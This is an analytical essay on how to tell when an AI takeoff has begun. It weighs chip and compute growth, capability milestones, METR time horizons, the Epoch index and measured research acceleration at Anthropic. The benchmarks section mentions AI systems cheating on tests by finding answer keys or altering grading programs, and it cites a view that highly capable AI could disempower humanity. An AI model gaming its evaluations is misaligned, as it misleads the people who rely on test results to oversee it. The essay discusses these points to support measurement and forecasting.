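Tests based on world output work because output normally grows by about 3% a year, so a doubling within one year would be extraordinary. Compute already grows faster than that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. An analyst who applied the 30% threshold or the one-year doubling to training compute would have declared a takeoff more than a decade ago. Christiano's criterion has the same problem, because the order of a four-year and a one-year doubling is uninformative for a quantity that doubles twice a year.

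A compute-based test for takeoff therefore needs a criterion other than a high growth rate, such as a shortening doubling time, the use of a large share of some limited resource, or a level of compute that matters because of what AI could do with it.

### A shortening doubling time

A fall in the doubling time is the measure closest to the idea of a takeoff, because it picks out acceleration and ignores steady growth. The simplest rule would be to declare a takeoff when the doubling time of chip sales halves. But that probably happened in 2023, when a rush of spending on chips had sales doubling in under five months. The Nvidia series suggests an average doubling time of about ten months since 2019, and that average includes the surge, so the earlier pace was presumably slower. By 2024 the doubling time had gone back up to nine months.

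Quarterly figures are also erratic. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the number of chips rose only about 65%. The rest of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful chip. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July, so its figures may reflect a lull between generations. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant.

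The size of the largest data centre is even worse for this purpose. In the plans that Epoch AI tracked in mid-2026, Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site would pass it until a Google site reached 2 million in October 2027. Another would reach 3.5 million six weeks later. The record would therefore stay flat for 15 months and then triple in a few weeks.

A more robust rule would require three doublings in a row, each at least a quarter shorter than the one before. The 2023 surge would not have met this rule, because sixfold growth in a year is fewer than three doublings. If the doubling time starts at nine months, the next three doublings would have to take at most about 6.8, 5.1 and 3.8 months. An analyst might wait up to 16 months for confirmation, plus the time companies take to publish their results. That is slow for a warning, because some forecasters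 expect the whole capability takeoff to last about 18 months.

### A share of world investment or electricity

AI's share of world investment cannot grow exponentially forever, so reaching a large share would be significant. Epoch AI projects that total capital spending on AI will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so AI would account for about 4% of all investment. If spending kept growing at the largest cloud companies' rate of about 70% a year, it would pass 10% of world investment in 2028.

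AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts (GW), about as much as New York State. The world uses about 3,500 GW of electricity on average, so AI's share is roughly 1%. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 10% around 2030.

These shares measure how much of the economy's resources people are committing to AI, so they are useful for judging its scale. But the 10% threshold is arbitrary, and investors could push spending past it because they expect a takeoff that never comes. A share can also stay low during a takeoff if better algorithms let developers get more from the chips they already have.

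### A level of compute tied to a capability

Instead of looking at growth, a forecaster could estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an AI with some important ability, then date the takeoff from when the largest training run reaches that amount. Davidson's model in the *Takeoff speeds report* works roughly this way. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

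Suppose, for illustration, that the important ability needs 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with 2025 algorithms, 2,000 times as much as Grok 4 used. The table shows how many years it would take to reach that level, starting from Grok 4.

| Growth in the largest run's physical compute | No efficiency gains | Efficiency grows 1.7 times a year | Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
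| 2.5 times a year | 8.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

The slower growth rate assumes that training runs can grow only as fast as chip sales. The dates also depend on how much compute the ability is assumed to need. If it needed 1,000 times more, it would arrive 2.7 years later in the fastest case and 7.5 years later in the slowest. This is the only one of the three rules that connects chips to what AI can do, but nobody knows how much compute the ability needs.

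| Rule | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute doubles within a year | Usual since the early 2010s |
| The doubling time of chip sales halves | Probably happened in 2023, then reversed |
| Three successive doublings, each at least a quarter shorter | Not met |
| AI takes 10% of world investment | About 4% |
| AI takes 10% of world electricity | About 1% |
| Largest run reaches 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in 2025 terms | Between 2028 and 2030 if efficiency grows 1.7 to 2.5 times a year |

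### What chip counts do well

Chips and data centres are physical, so outsiders can check them in a way they could not check a claim about the quality of a secret algorithm. Huawei publishes much less than an American company has to, but Epoch AI could still estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on such checks in its proposal for the United States and China to pause AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) says that under this proposal each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

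Estimates of the world's computing power can still be checked only in part. Epoch AI's survey of data centres covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also describes trade figures consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

Growth in chips can also be seen early, because chips come near the start of the chain from spending to output. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and their construction is visible from space. Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Forecasters can therefore put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest training runs over the next year or two, which they can't do with capability tests or economic statistics.

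### Where chip counts mislead

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading AI developers together used less than half. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts and adverts on Instagram.

Developers can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power, and their share grows by about a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's supply, so growth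 in training runs could slow without any change in the chip industry.

Companies can quickly rent out their chips or put them to a different use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which greatly increased what Anthropic could do but left the world total unchanged. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. Chip sales don't measure such shifts in use, which may be among the more important developments in AI.

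AI capability can also stay the same while chips accumulate. In Gan's model, compute quadruples in a year, so a research path that would take half of a company's compute now would take one eighth if the company started a year later. During a pause in AI development, a chip count would overstate recent progress but correctly indicate that progress could resume quickly.

Spending figures combine price and quantity. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Part of the gap comes from better chips and part from a different mix of chips. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 gave more than four times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and one of Google's chips gave nearly six times as much. But the figures for Google's chips are based on what Google pays its suppliers, whereas Nvidia's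 include Nvidia's profit. A shift towards Google's chips would therefore look like a sudden improvement in technology, even though some of the apparent gain would come from leaving out a profit margin.

Training compute is hard to track because companies no longer publish it. Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so the largest run may have used far more compute than Grok 4's, the largest known. If the trend of fivefold growth a year had continued, the largest run would have passed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by the end of 2025, but nobody outside the companies could confirm it.

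Growth in chip sales may also slow for reasons that have little to do with AI progress. Epoch AI concluded that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. Electricity could become the next limit. Money could too, since the capital spending of five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage of any of these would lengthen the doubling time even if AI were improving faster than ever.

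### A software-led acceleration

If AI systems quickly improve their own algorithms, chip counts may not show it. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Whether that can happen depends on how much AI progress speeds up further research, but if it does, growth in chips is by definition not the cause.

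In Gan's scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to surpassing top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, the same timetable as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Compute grows eightfold over that period. The pace of progress depends on the square root of research compute, multiplied by how productive the current AI makes research. By the end, the extra chips make progress about 2.8 times faster and better AI makes it 10 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 28 times.

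The last three months bring half of the capability gain, but compute grows by only about 41% in that time, the same as in every earlier three-month period. The scenario also assumes that three quarters of the risk of a catastrophe falls in the last three months. If that is right, an analyst who dated the takeoff by chips would see no change in the growth rate during its most dangerous part.

### An acceleration in chip production

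AI could also speed up growth in computing power by designing better chips, improving the machines that make them, or helping to build factories. Better designs would appear first, because existing factories can make them. Suppose that in 2028 AI helps engineers design a chip twice as powerful as the one they would otherwise have made, at the same manufacturing cost. As the new chip replaces the old model over a year, growth in computing power sold rises from 2.5 times to 5 times. The next year, growth returns to 2.5 times unless AI finds another improvement of the same size. A single breakthrough would look much like the surge of 2023, and only a series of them would keep shortening the doubling time.

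Prices could help show whether a boom comes from buyers or from AI making chips easier to produce. When buyers cause a boom, chips become scarcer and more expensive, as in 2026, when the price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30%. If AI were the cause, the price of computing would fall faster than usual while sales grew. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. A much larger improvement for several years in a row, across all the main manufacturers, would be good evidence of an AI-driven acceleration.

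Factory capacity would limit growth in computing power. In a discussion of why new systems take so long to deploy, Nesov points out in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that each kind of component needs its own factory capacity and workers, as does assembly. Twice as many processors are of little use without twice as much memory, cooling and power. Responding to Cotra's suggestion that superhuman AI might develop nanotechnology within a year or two, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) urges forecasters to think harder about what physical construction requires.

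A long acceleration in chip production would also become obvious in the rest of the economy. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers have most of the world's AI chips, growing their compute fourfold each year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, about as much as total world investment today. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

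## Dating a takeoff by capability milestones

A capability milestone describes what AI can do. Chips are an input, so anyone who dates a takeoff by them still has to guess what AI will be able to do with them. To date a takeoff by milestones, a forecaster picks one level of ability as the start and a higher one as the end, then estimates when AI will reach each. Forecasters have picked very different levels, which explains part of their disagreement about how long a takeoff will last.

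### Where the takeoff starts and ends

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson describes superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at almost every cognitive task. He measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to when it could readily automate all of them. He thinks the more important disagreement is about how long AI will be weaker than people but already hugely useful.

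The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan reports that the group estimates this takeoff would last 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that no regulation or deliberate caution slows the companies down.

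| Who uses it | Start | End | Estimated length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Less than a year (Davidson's best guess) |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | 3 years (his median) |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | TED-AI | 1.5 years at full speed |

Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Someone who expects a three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense and someone who expects a one-year takeoff in Bostrom's sense may therefore be describing consecutive parts of the same four-year period. The Automated Coder milestone is harder to place in that sequence because it concerns a single occupation. It could arrive while AI can automate much less than 20% of all cognitive work, or well after AI has passed that level.

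### How Davidson gets from tasks to dates

"Readily" means organisations have only a year to adapt, so an AI that could process insurance claims only after insurers spent three years rebuilding their records would not count. The tasks are small parts of jobs and include the mental side of manual work, such as a plumber deciding what is causing a leak.

He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as driving, might be enough to reach 5%. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy.

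To turn the two milestones into a length of time, he divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. His median for full human-level ability is 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which puts the 20% level at 10<sup>32</sup>. He then interpolates between the two levels. If each further 20% of tasks needed the same multiple of compute, AI would need 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP for 40% of tasks, 10<sup>34</sup> for 60% and 10<sup>35</sup> for 80%.

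To estimate the speed of takeoff, he began with a simple calculation that leaves out any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, then more slowly once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Growth averages about threefold a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years. A more careful model of human investment raises this to about 12 years. When AI also automates part of the research, the takeoff shortens to about five years.

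Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median fell to about three years, partly because the runs often had a smaller gap and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work. Finally, he used his judgment to adjust the results for possible sudden jumps in ability and for delays that the model leaves out.

| Chance that the takeoff is at least this short | Model runs | Davidson's own view in 2023 |
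|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

If he counts only tasks in software and hardware research, his median rises from three years to five. AI would probably be able to do 20% of AI research before it could do 20% of all cognitive work, so the research takeoff starts earlier.

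The model's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Effective compute has recently grown 8- to 13-fold a year, faster than the simple calculation assumed. At that rate, it would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about four years instead of eight. But that growth depends partly on developers taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long.

It is also hard to tell whether Davidson's takeoff has begun. In 2023 he judged that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year and automating 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year. But the milestone depends on what AI could do, and sales measure how much people use it, so an estimate based on sales will date the start of the takeoff too late if firms are slow to adopt AI.

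The forecast also doesn't include the abilities that matter most for losing control of AI. Davidson says his framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. He believes that AI able to do all cognitive tasks could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, so that danger will probably arrive by the end of the takeoff he forecasts.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

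In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their earlier forecasts were about three months old. They revised them mainly because AI agents were improving at coding faster than the two men had expected.

In August the AI Futures Project said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. A reader commenting on that update quoted the project's figures, in which Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model had given 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought was too confident.

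Kokotajlo compares these dates with *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in 2025. The group estimates that events are moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. The AI Futures Project had not been clear about this before, and some of its forecasters had made different assumptions. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, which it recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If governments do intervene, a late milestone will not show that the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

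### Why equal steps take unequal time

A forecaster who estimates when a takeoff will end from its start date and AI's progress so far can be badly wrong. Gan's model shows why, using a takeoff in which AI takes 18 months to get from an Automated Coder (0 on a capability index) to TED-AI (1).

Progress in the model speeds up because compute keeps growing and better AI makes research more productive. Solving Gan's equation for the number of months *t* that it takes to reach a level *F* gives:

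*t* = 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 2.03 × (1 − 10<sup>−*F*</sup>))

| Level on the index | Months since the Automated Coder | Months spent on this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 2 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 |

Growth in compute accounts for some of the slow start. If AI did not make research more productive and the takeoff lasted 18 months, the halfway point would come after about 11 months. The rest of the delay comes from AI speeding up its own improvement. With that speedup included and the other assumptions unchanged, the first half of a 36-month takeoff would take about 32 months and the second about 4.

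An observer in this world who sees the index reach 0.25 after 11 months, and assumes steady progress, would expect the takeoff to last another 33 months, but only seven would remain. At the halfway mark, they would expect another 15 months when only three remained.

The model's tenfold rise in research productivity is a guess, and the halfway point would fall elsewhere on a different index. But the same problem affects any index if AI increasingly speeds up its own improvement. An observer should track both how far AI has come and how the pace is changing.

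### Time horizons

The best-known continuous measure of progress comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR gives an AI a set of mostly software tasks and measures each task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. The AI's success rate generally falls as the tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50%. An AI with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

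METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later found a problem in its modelling and cut the values for recent systems by up to 20%. Others estimate longer doubling times for the recent period, with Kokotajlo using four months and Lifland four and a half.

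The most recent usable measurement is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026 and estimated at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks hard enough for the AI to fail about half the time. Once an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve researchers fit to the data. METR has also said that the figures it published in June 2026 are not robust.

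Time horizons are attractive for dating milestones because their units are easy to understand. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double seven times. AI would reach the milestone in November 2027 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, in July 2028 if it doubled every four months, and in December 2029 at the average pace since 2019.

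But nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon needed at an 80% success rate from three years to one, because an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, that change alone brought his forecast date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project now says it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough. Its forecasters also disagree strongly with others about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal.

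Extrapolations of time horizons have been uncertain and have also underestimated progress. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra reports that her mid-January forecast of time horizons already looked clearly too conservative by early March. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. It says that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long projects by mid-2028.

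### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score, so it doesn't depend on any single test. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167.

Steady progress on this index appears as a straight line. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at 14 or 15 points a year, which closely matches the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra about 13 months later. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. If that is right, a straight line means effective compute is growing by a constant factor each year, and a takeoff would bend the line upwards.

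Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Under a rule that dates takeoff to a near-doubling of the slope, takeoff would have begun then. But the pace has been roughly constant since, so the change looks more like a one-time increase in pace than the start of a continuing acceleration.

The index has no natural threshold, and we can't infer from a score of 167 what work an AI can take over. If progress continues at 15 points a year from the 161 that the AI Futures Project used in August, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for an Automated Coder corresponds to a score of about 190, and Lifland's mid-2030 date to about 220. The index can't show which of them is right. It is better for checking whether progress has sped up than for deciding whether AI has reached a milestone.

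### Tests that stop working

Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, took 14 months to saturate. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026.

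A saturated test is a poor end point for a takeoff, because scores level off even if AI keeps improving. A test can also make progress look faster than it was if most of its problems are about equally hard, because a small improvement then takes an AI from solving few of them to solving nearly all. Test questions may also leak into the training data, so that a high score partly reflects memorization. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month or that researchers keep secret.

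A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects an AI to a test and determines what tools and memory it has. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the AI's memory. A milestone of 90% on this test would therefore have been reached with the second harness but not the first. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, but the other is arguably closer to what people can get from the system in practice.

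Testers must also decide how to score tasks on which an AI cheats, for example by finding the answer key or changing the program that marks its work. Suppose an AI attempts 20 tasks of the same length, solves 9 properly and passes 3 by cheating. Its success rate is 45% if testers count cheating as failure, 53% if they leave out those three tasks, and 60% if they accept every pass. Its 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

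### Milestones that nobody can declare reached

The Automated Coder avoids these problems because it is defined by a choice a company would make, not by a score. But a company can keep both its engineers and its AI, so it is unlikely to make that choice. Only its managers could say which it would give up, and they might not know. The group's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, is more exact. Under AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a company reaches it when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Outsiders would still need the company's internal data to check whether it had reached the milestone.

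Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that judging whether some kinds of automation have happened will be messy and slow, and slower still for outsiders if companies don't release their most powerful AIs quickly. Even a public milestone can be unclear. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. During the year she decided she had been wrong, then found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed.

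People also look for different signs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a professor in China who would treat 10,000 lines of entirely correct code from one AI as a milestone. A forecaster at a non-profit would watch for companies using their most advanced systems only internally. A researcher at a large technology company would look for AI getting better at judging research ideas in fields it had not trained on. These signs could appear years apart. The forecaster's sign might also have another cause, such as a company holding back a system because it was unsafe.

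### Uneven ability

AI is already far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so it doesn't move along the single scale that milestones like "20% of cognitive tasks" suggest. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft compares intellectual work to a landscape. The area of each region is the size of its market, and its height is how hard it is for AI. The distance to cross during a takeoff is the difference in height between the easiest valuable tasks and the hardest.

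On this view, some of Davidson's evidence measures the wrong thing. He looks at how much more compute AI needs to go from beginner to expert within one field, such as the board game Go. But AI passed the whole human range in some fields before it had begun to enter it in others, so evidence from a single field is a poor guide to the distance between fields. The reviewer thinks comparisons between fields are better evidence, that they give a minimum for the gap, and that Davidson should not have averaged that minimum with lower figures. A larger gap would mean a slower takeoff.

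The reviewer nevertheless expects a faster takeoff, because a new technique might suddenly make AI much more capable in a way the model can't represent. The reviewer also objects that nobody has tested the model against the past, for instance by starting it in 2012 and checking whether it predicts the next ten years. Davidson's three-year median is therefore more useful for showing what his assumptions imply than as a forecast.

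Uneven abilities can leave AI just short of a milestone for a long time. Davidson suggests that machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked on farms, without getting close to doing all of them, and people moved to other work. AI could similarly automate 20% or even 80% of the tasks of 2020 and still be decades from 100%. The definition of TED-AI allows a little room with the phrase "virtually all", but observers could easily disagree about whether a remaining weakness is small enough to ignore.

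### How two people can date the same milestone years apart

Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same group and use the same definition of an Automated Coder, but in April their median forecasts for when one would arrive were two years apart. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters attributed part of the difference to how each counts the time for tasks that many people do in parallel. Another part comes from Kokotajlo's argument that AI doesn't need to handle very long tasks if it improves fast enough to stay ahead of what the work requires. Of the remaining differences, the forecaster thought the largest was intuition about where progress in coding agents leads.

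Lifland also adds time for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He did the same with the group's earlier model, which predicted December 2028 for the superhuman coder. His own estimate was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. He also worries that a shortage of good training data could slow progress.

The August update replaced time horizons as the main way of dating the Automated Coder. The new method starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters take uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

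months to wait = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 21 months. The table changes one number at a time, using values from the update, and counts from August 2026.

| Assumption | Months to wait | Date of the Automated Coder |
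|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible value | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Even if everyone agrees on the definition, the formula and the pace of improvement, disagreement about how much AI speeds up engineers today can move the date by more than two and a half years. The required uplift matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling.

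The formula is a simplified version of the group's full model, in which AI also speeds up its own development. According to the reader who quoted the project's figures, the full model gives a median of October 2027, with a central 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

The group also dates the Automated Coder from time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the same person guessed the parameters for all three, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The agreement would be better evidence if different people had chosen the numbers for each method without seeing the others.

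A reader of the update raised a more basic objection. Even if AI makes engineers 20 times faster, a company with no engineers produces nothing unless the AI can work without them. One of the forecasters replied that AI will gradually take over the coding until it does all of it, so uplift shows how close it is to full automation. That seems reasonable if AI takes over the last human tasks as smoothly as the earlier ones. But if people still have to decide what to build, or check work they can't yet trust AI to check, uplift could become very large long before a company would choose AI over all its engineers.

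## Measuring whether AI research is speeding up

AI can speed up a company's research long before it can replace the company's engineers. Measuring the pace of research is a direct way to look for the short feedback loop, in which capable AI helps to improve AI. That loop needs no new chips or sales, so the pace of research could change before chip counts or world output do. But people cite several different quantities as evidence of a speed-up, and one can be very large while another has hardly changed.

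### Four quantities that people call a speed-up

- The share of code that AI writes.
- The share of research work that AI leads, meaning that AI carries out the work and people supervise it.
- The speed-up of researchers, which is how many times longer their work would take without AI.
- The acceleration of overall progress due to AI, which is how many times faster AI systems improve than they would if researchers had no AI to help them.

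Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 25 days writing code and 75 days choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. If AI then writes 80% of the code in negligible time, the project takes 80 days, so researchers are 1.25 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code, they would be only 1.33 times as fast.

Overall progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's discoveries. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of research effort, progress is 1.12 times as fast as before.

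| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 80% |
| Share of research time that AI has taken over | 20% |
| Speed-up of researchers | 1.25 times |
| Acceleration of overall progress | 1.12 times |

The example leaves out the ideas that researchers try only because code now takes little effort to write. In Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, one Anthropic researcher said that promising directions now turn up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The true speed-up could therefore be larger than the time saved.

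### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for research as a whole. If each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast in every economic model he tried. That assumption matters a lot, because an AI that uses three lines where a person would use one produces more code without getting more done. Others at METR disagree with him.

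Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. On this index, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic did the ratings itself and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or apply the list to another company.

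The rise is steep partly because the index counts a category only once AI leads it, so a modest gain in reliability could add many categories within a few months. The index also misses most of what AI currently contributes. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took people no time, and AI helped with nothing else, researchers would be about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead.

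The most dramatic figures come from staff surveys. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. If staff were 12 times as productive while overall progress doubled, each doubling of their productivity would add only about 21% to the pace of progress.

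### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models and training compute figures, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Their main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*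 mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

The estimate depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier published figure of 1.7 did not include the newest ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders who rely on released models will therefore detect a speed-up months late, if at all.

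METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped to start it, but METR does not think they can explain why the acceleration has lasted. The timing also fits AI being the cause, since the scores began to climb faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

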